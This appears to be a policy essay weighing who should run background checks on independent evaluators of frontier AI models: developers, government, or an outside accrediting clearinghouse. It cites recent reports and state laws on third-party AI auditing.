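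The leading companies already largely decide who tests their models, what is tested, who pays and what the public learns, according to Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) adds that evaluators who need access to the next model may feel pressure to avoid unwelcome findings. A background check run by the company would add to that pressure.

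Screening could also reduce the number of evaluators. In a report on security rules for AI companies, RAND warns that overly strict requirements can shut out small firms. A large consultancy can afford secure rooms and a vetting department more easily than three scientists with a grant, who may be more willing to displease the developer.

Government screening would take the decision away from the company, but the government has interests of its own. According to Tech Policy Press, the White House decided to keep its framework for testing new AI models secret, and the process had been running without published criteria. If officials vetted evaluators the same way, a rejected scientist couldn't tell whether the reason was a security concern or a critical article they had written.

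An outside body could do the vetting instead. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse, funded by fees from companies that opt in, that would accredit AI auditors and assign them to audits. Those companies would no longer pick their own auditors. If the clearinghouse also ran the background checks, an evaluator who tests models for four developers would need one $500 check instead of four.

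Parts of such a system exist. In September 2026, California passed a law that lets a state agency recognize organizations with the expertise and independence to evaluate AI, though Kalkar and colleagues point out that it doesn't require any developer to use them. An Illinois law will require yearly independent audits of the largest developers from 2028. Both laws deal with organizations, so somebody would still have to check the individual evaluators, because even an excellent auditing firm can employ a dishonest grader.

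An outside body would have weaknesses too. It couldn't search the terrorist watchlist without the government's help. Foreign intelligence services would want its files, which would list everyone with access to the most dangerous AI systems. The companies that fund it could also put pressure on it, as could politicians. The federation warns in its own memo that recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less independent.

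Developers will probably want some say over who enters their buildings, and they have a precedent. Charnock and colleagues note that countries must consent to each inspector from the International Atomic Energy Agency, partly to protect industrial secrets. Charnock and colleagues also propose that a developer that refuses to give evaluators information should tell them its specific reason. Similarly, a developer could object to a named evaluator by giving its reason in writing to the outside body, which would decide the matter and publish how often each company had objected. A company would then have to explain why it turned away every critic, while turning away one evaluator in 50 would look careful.
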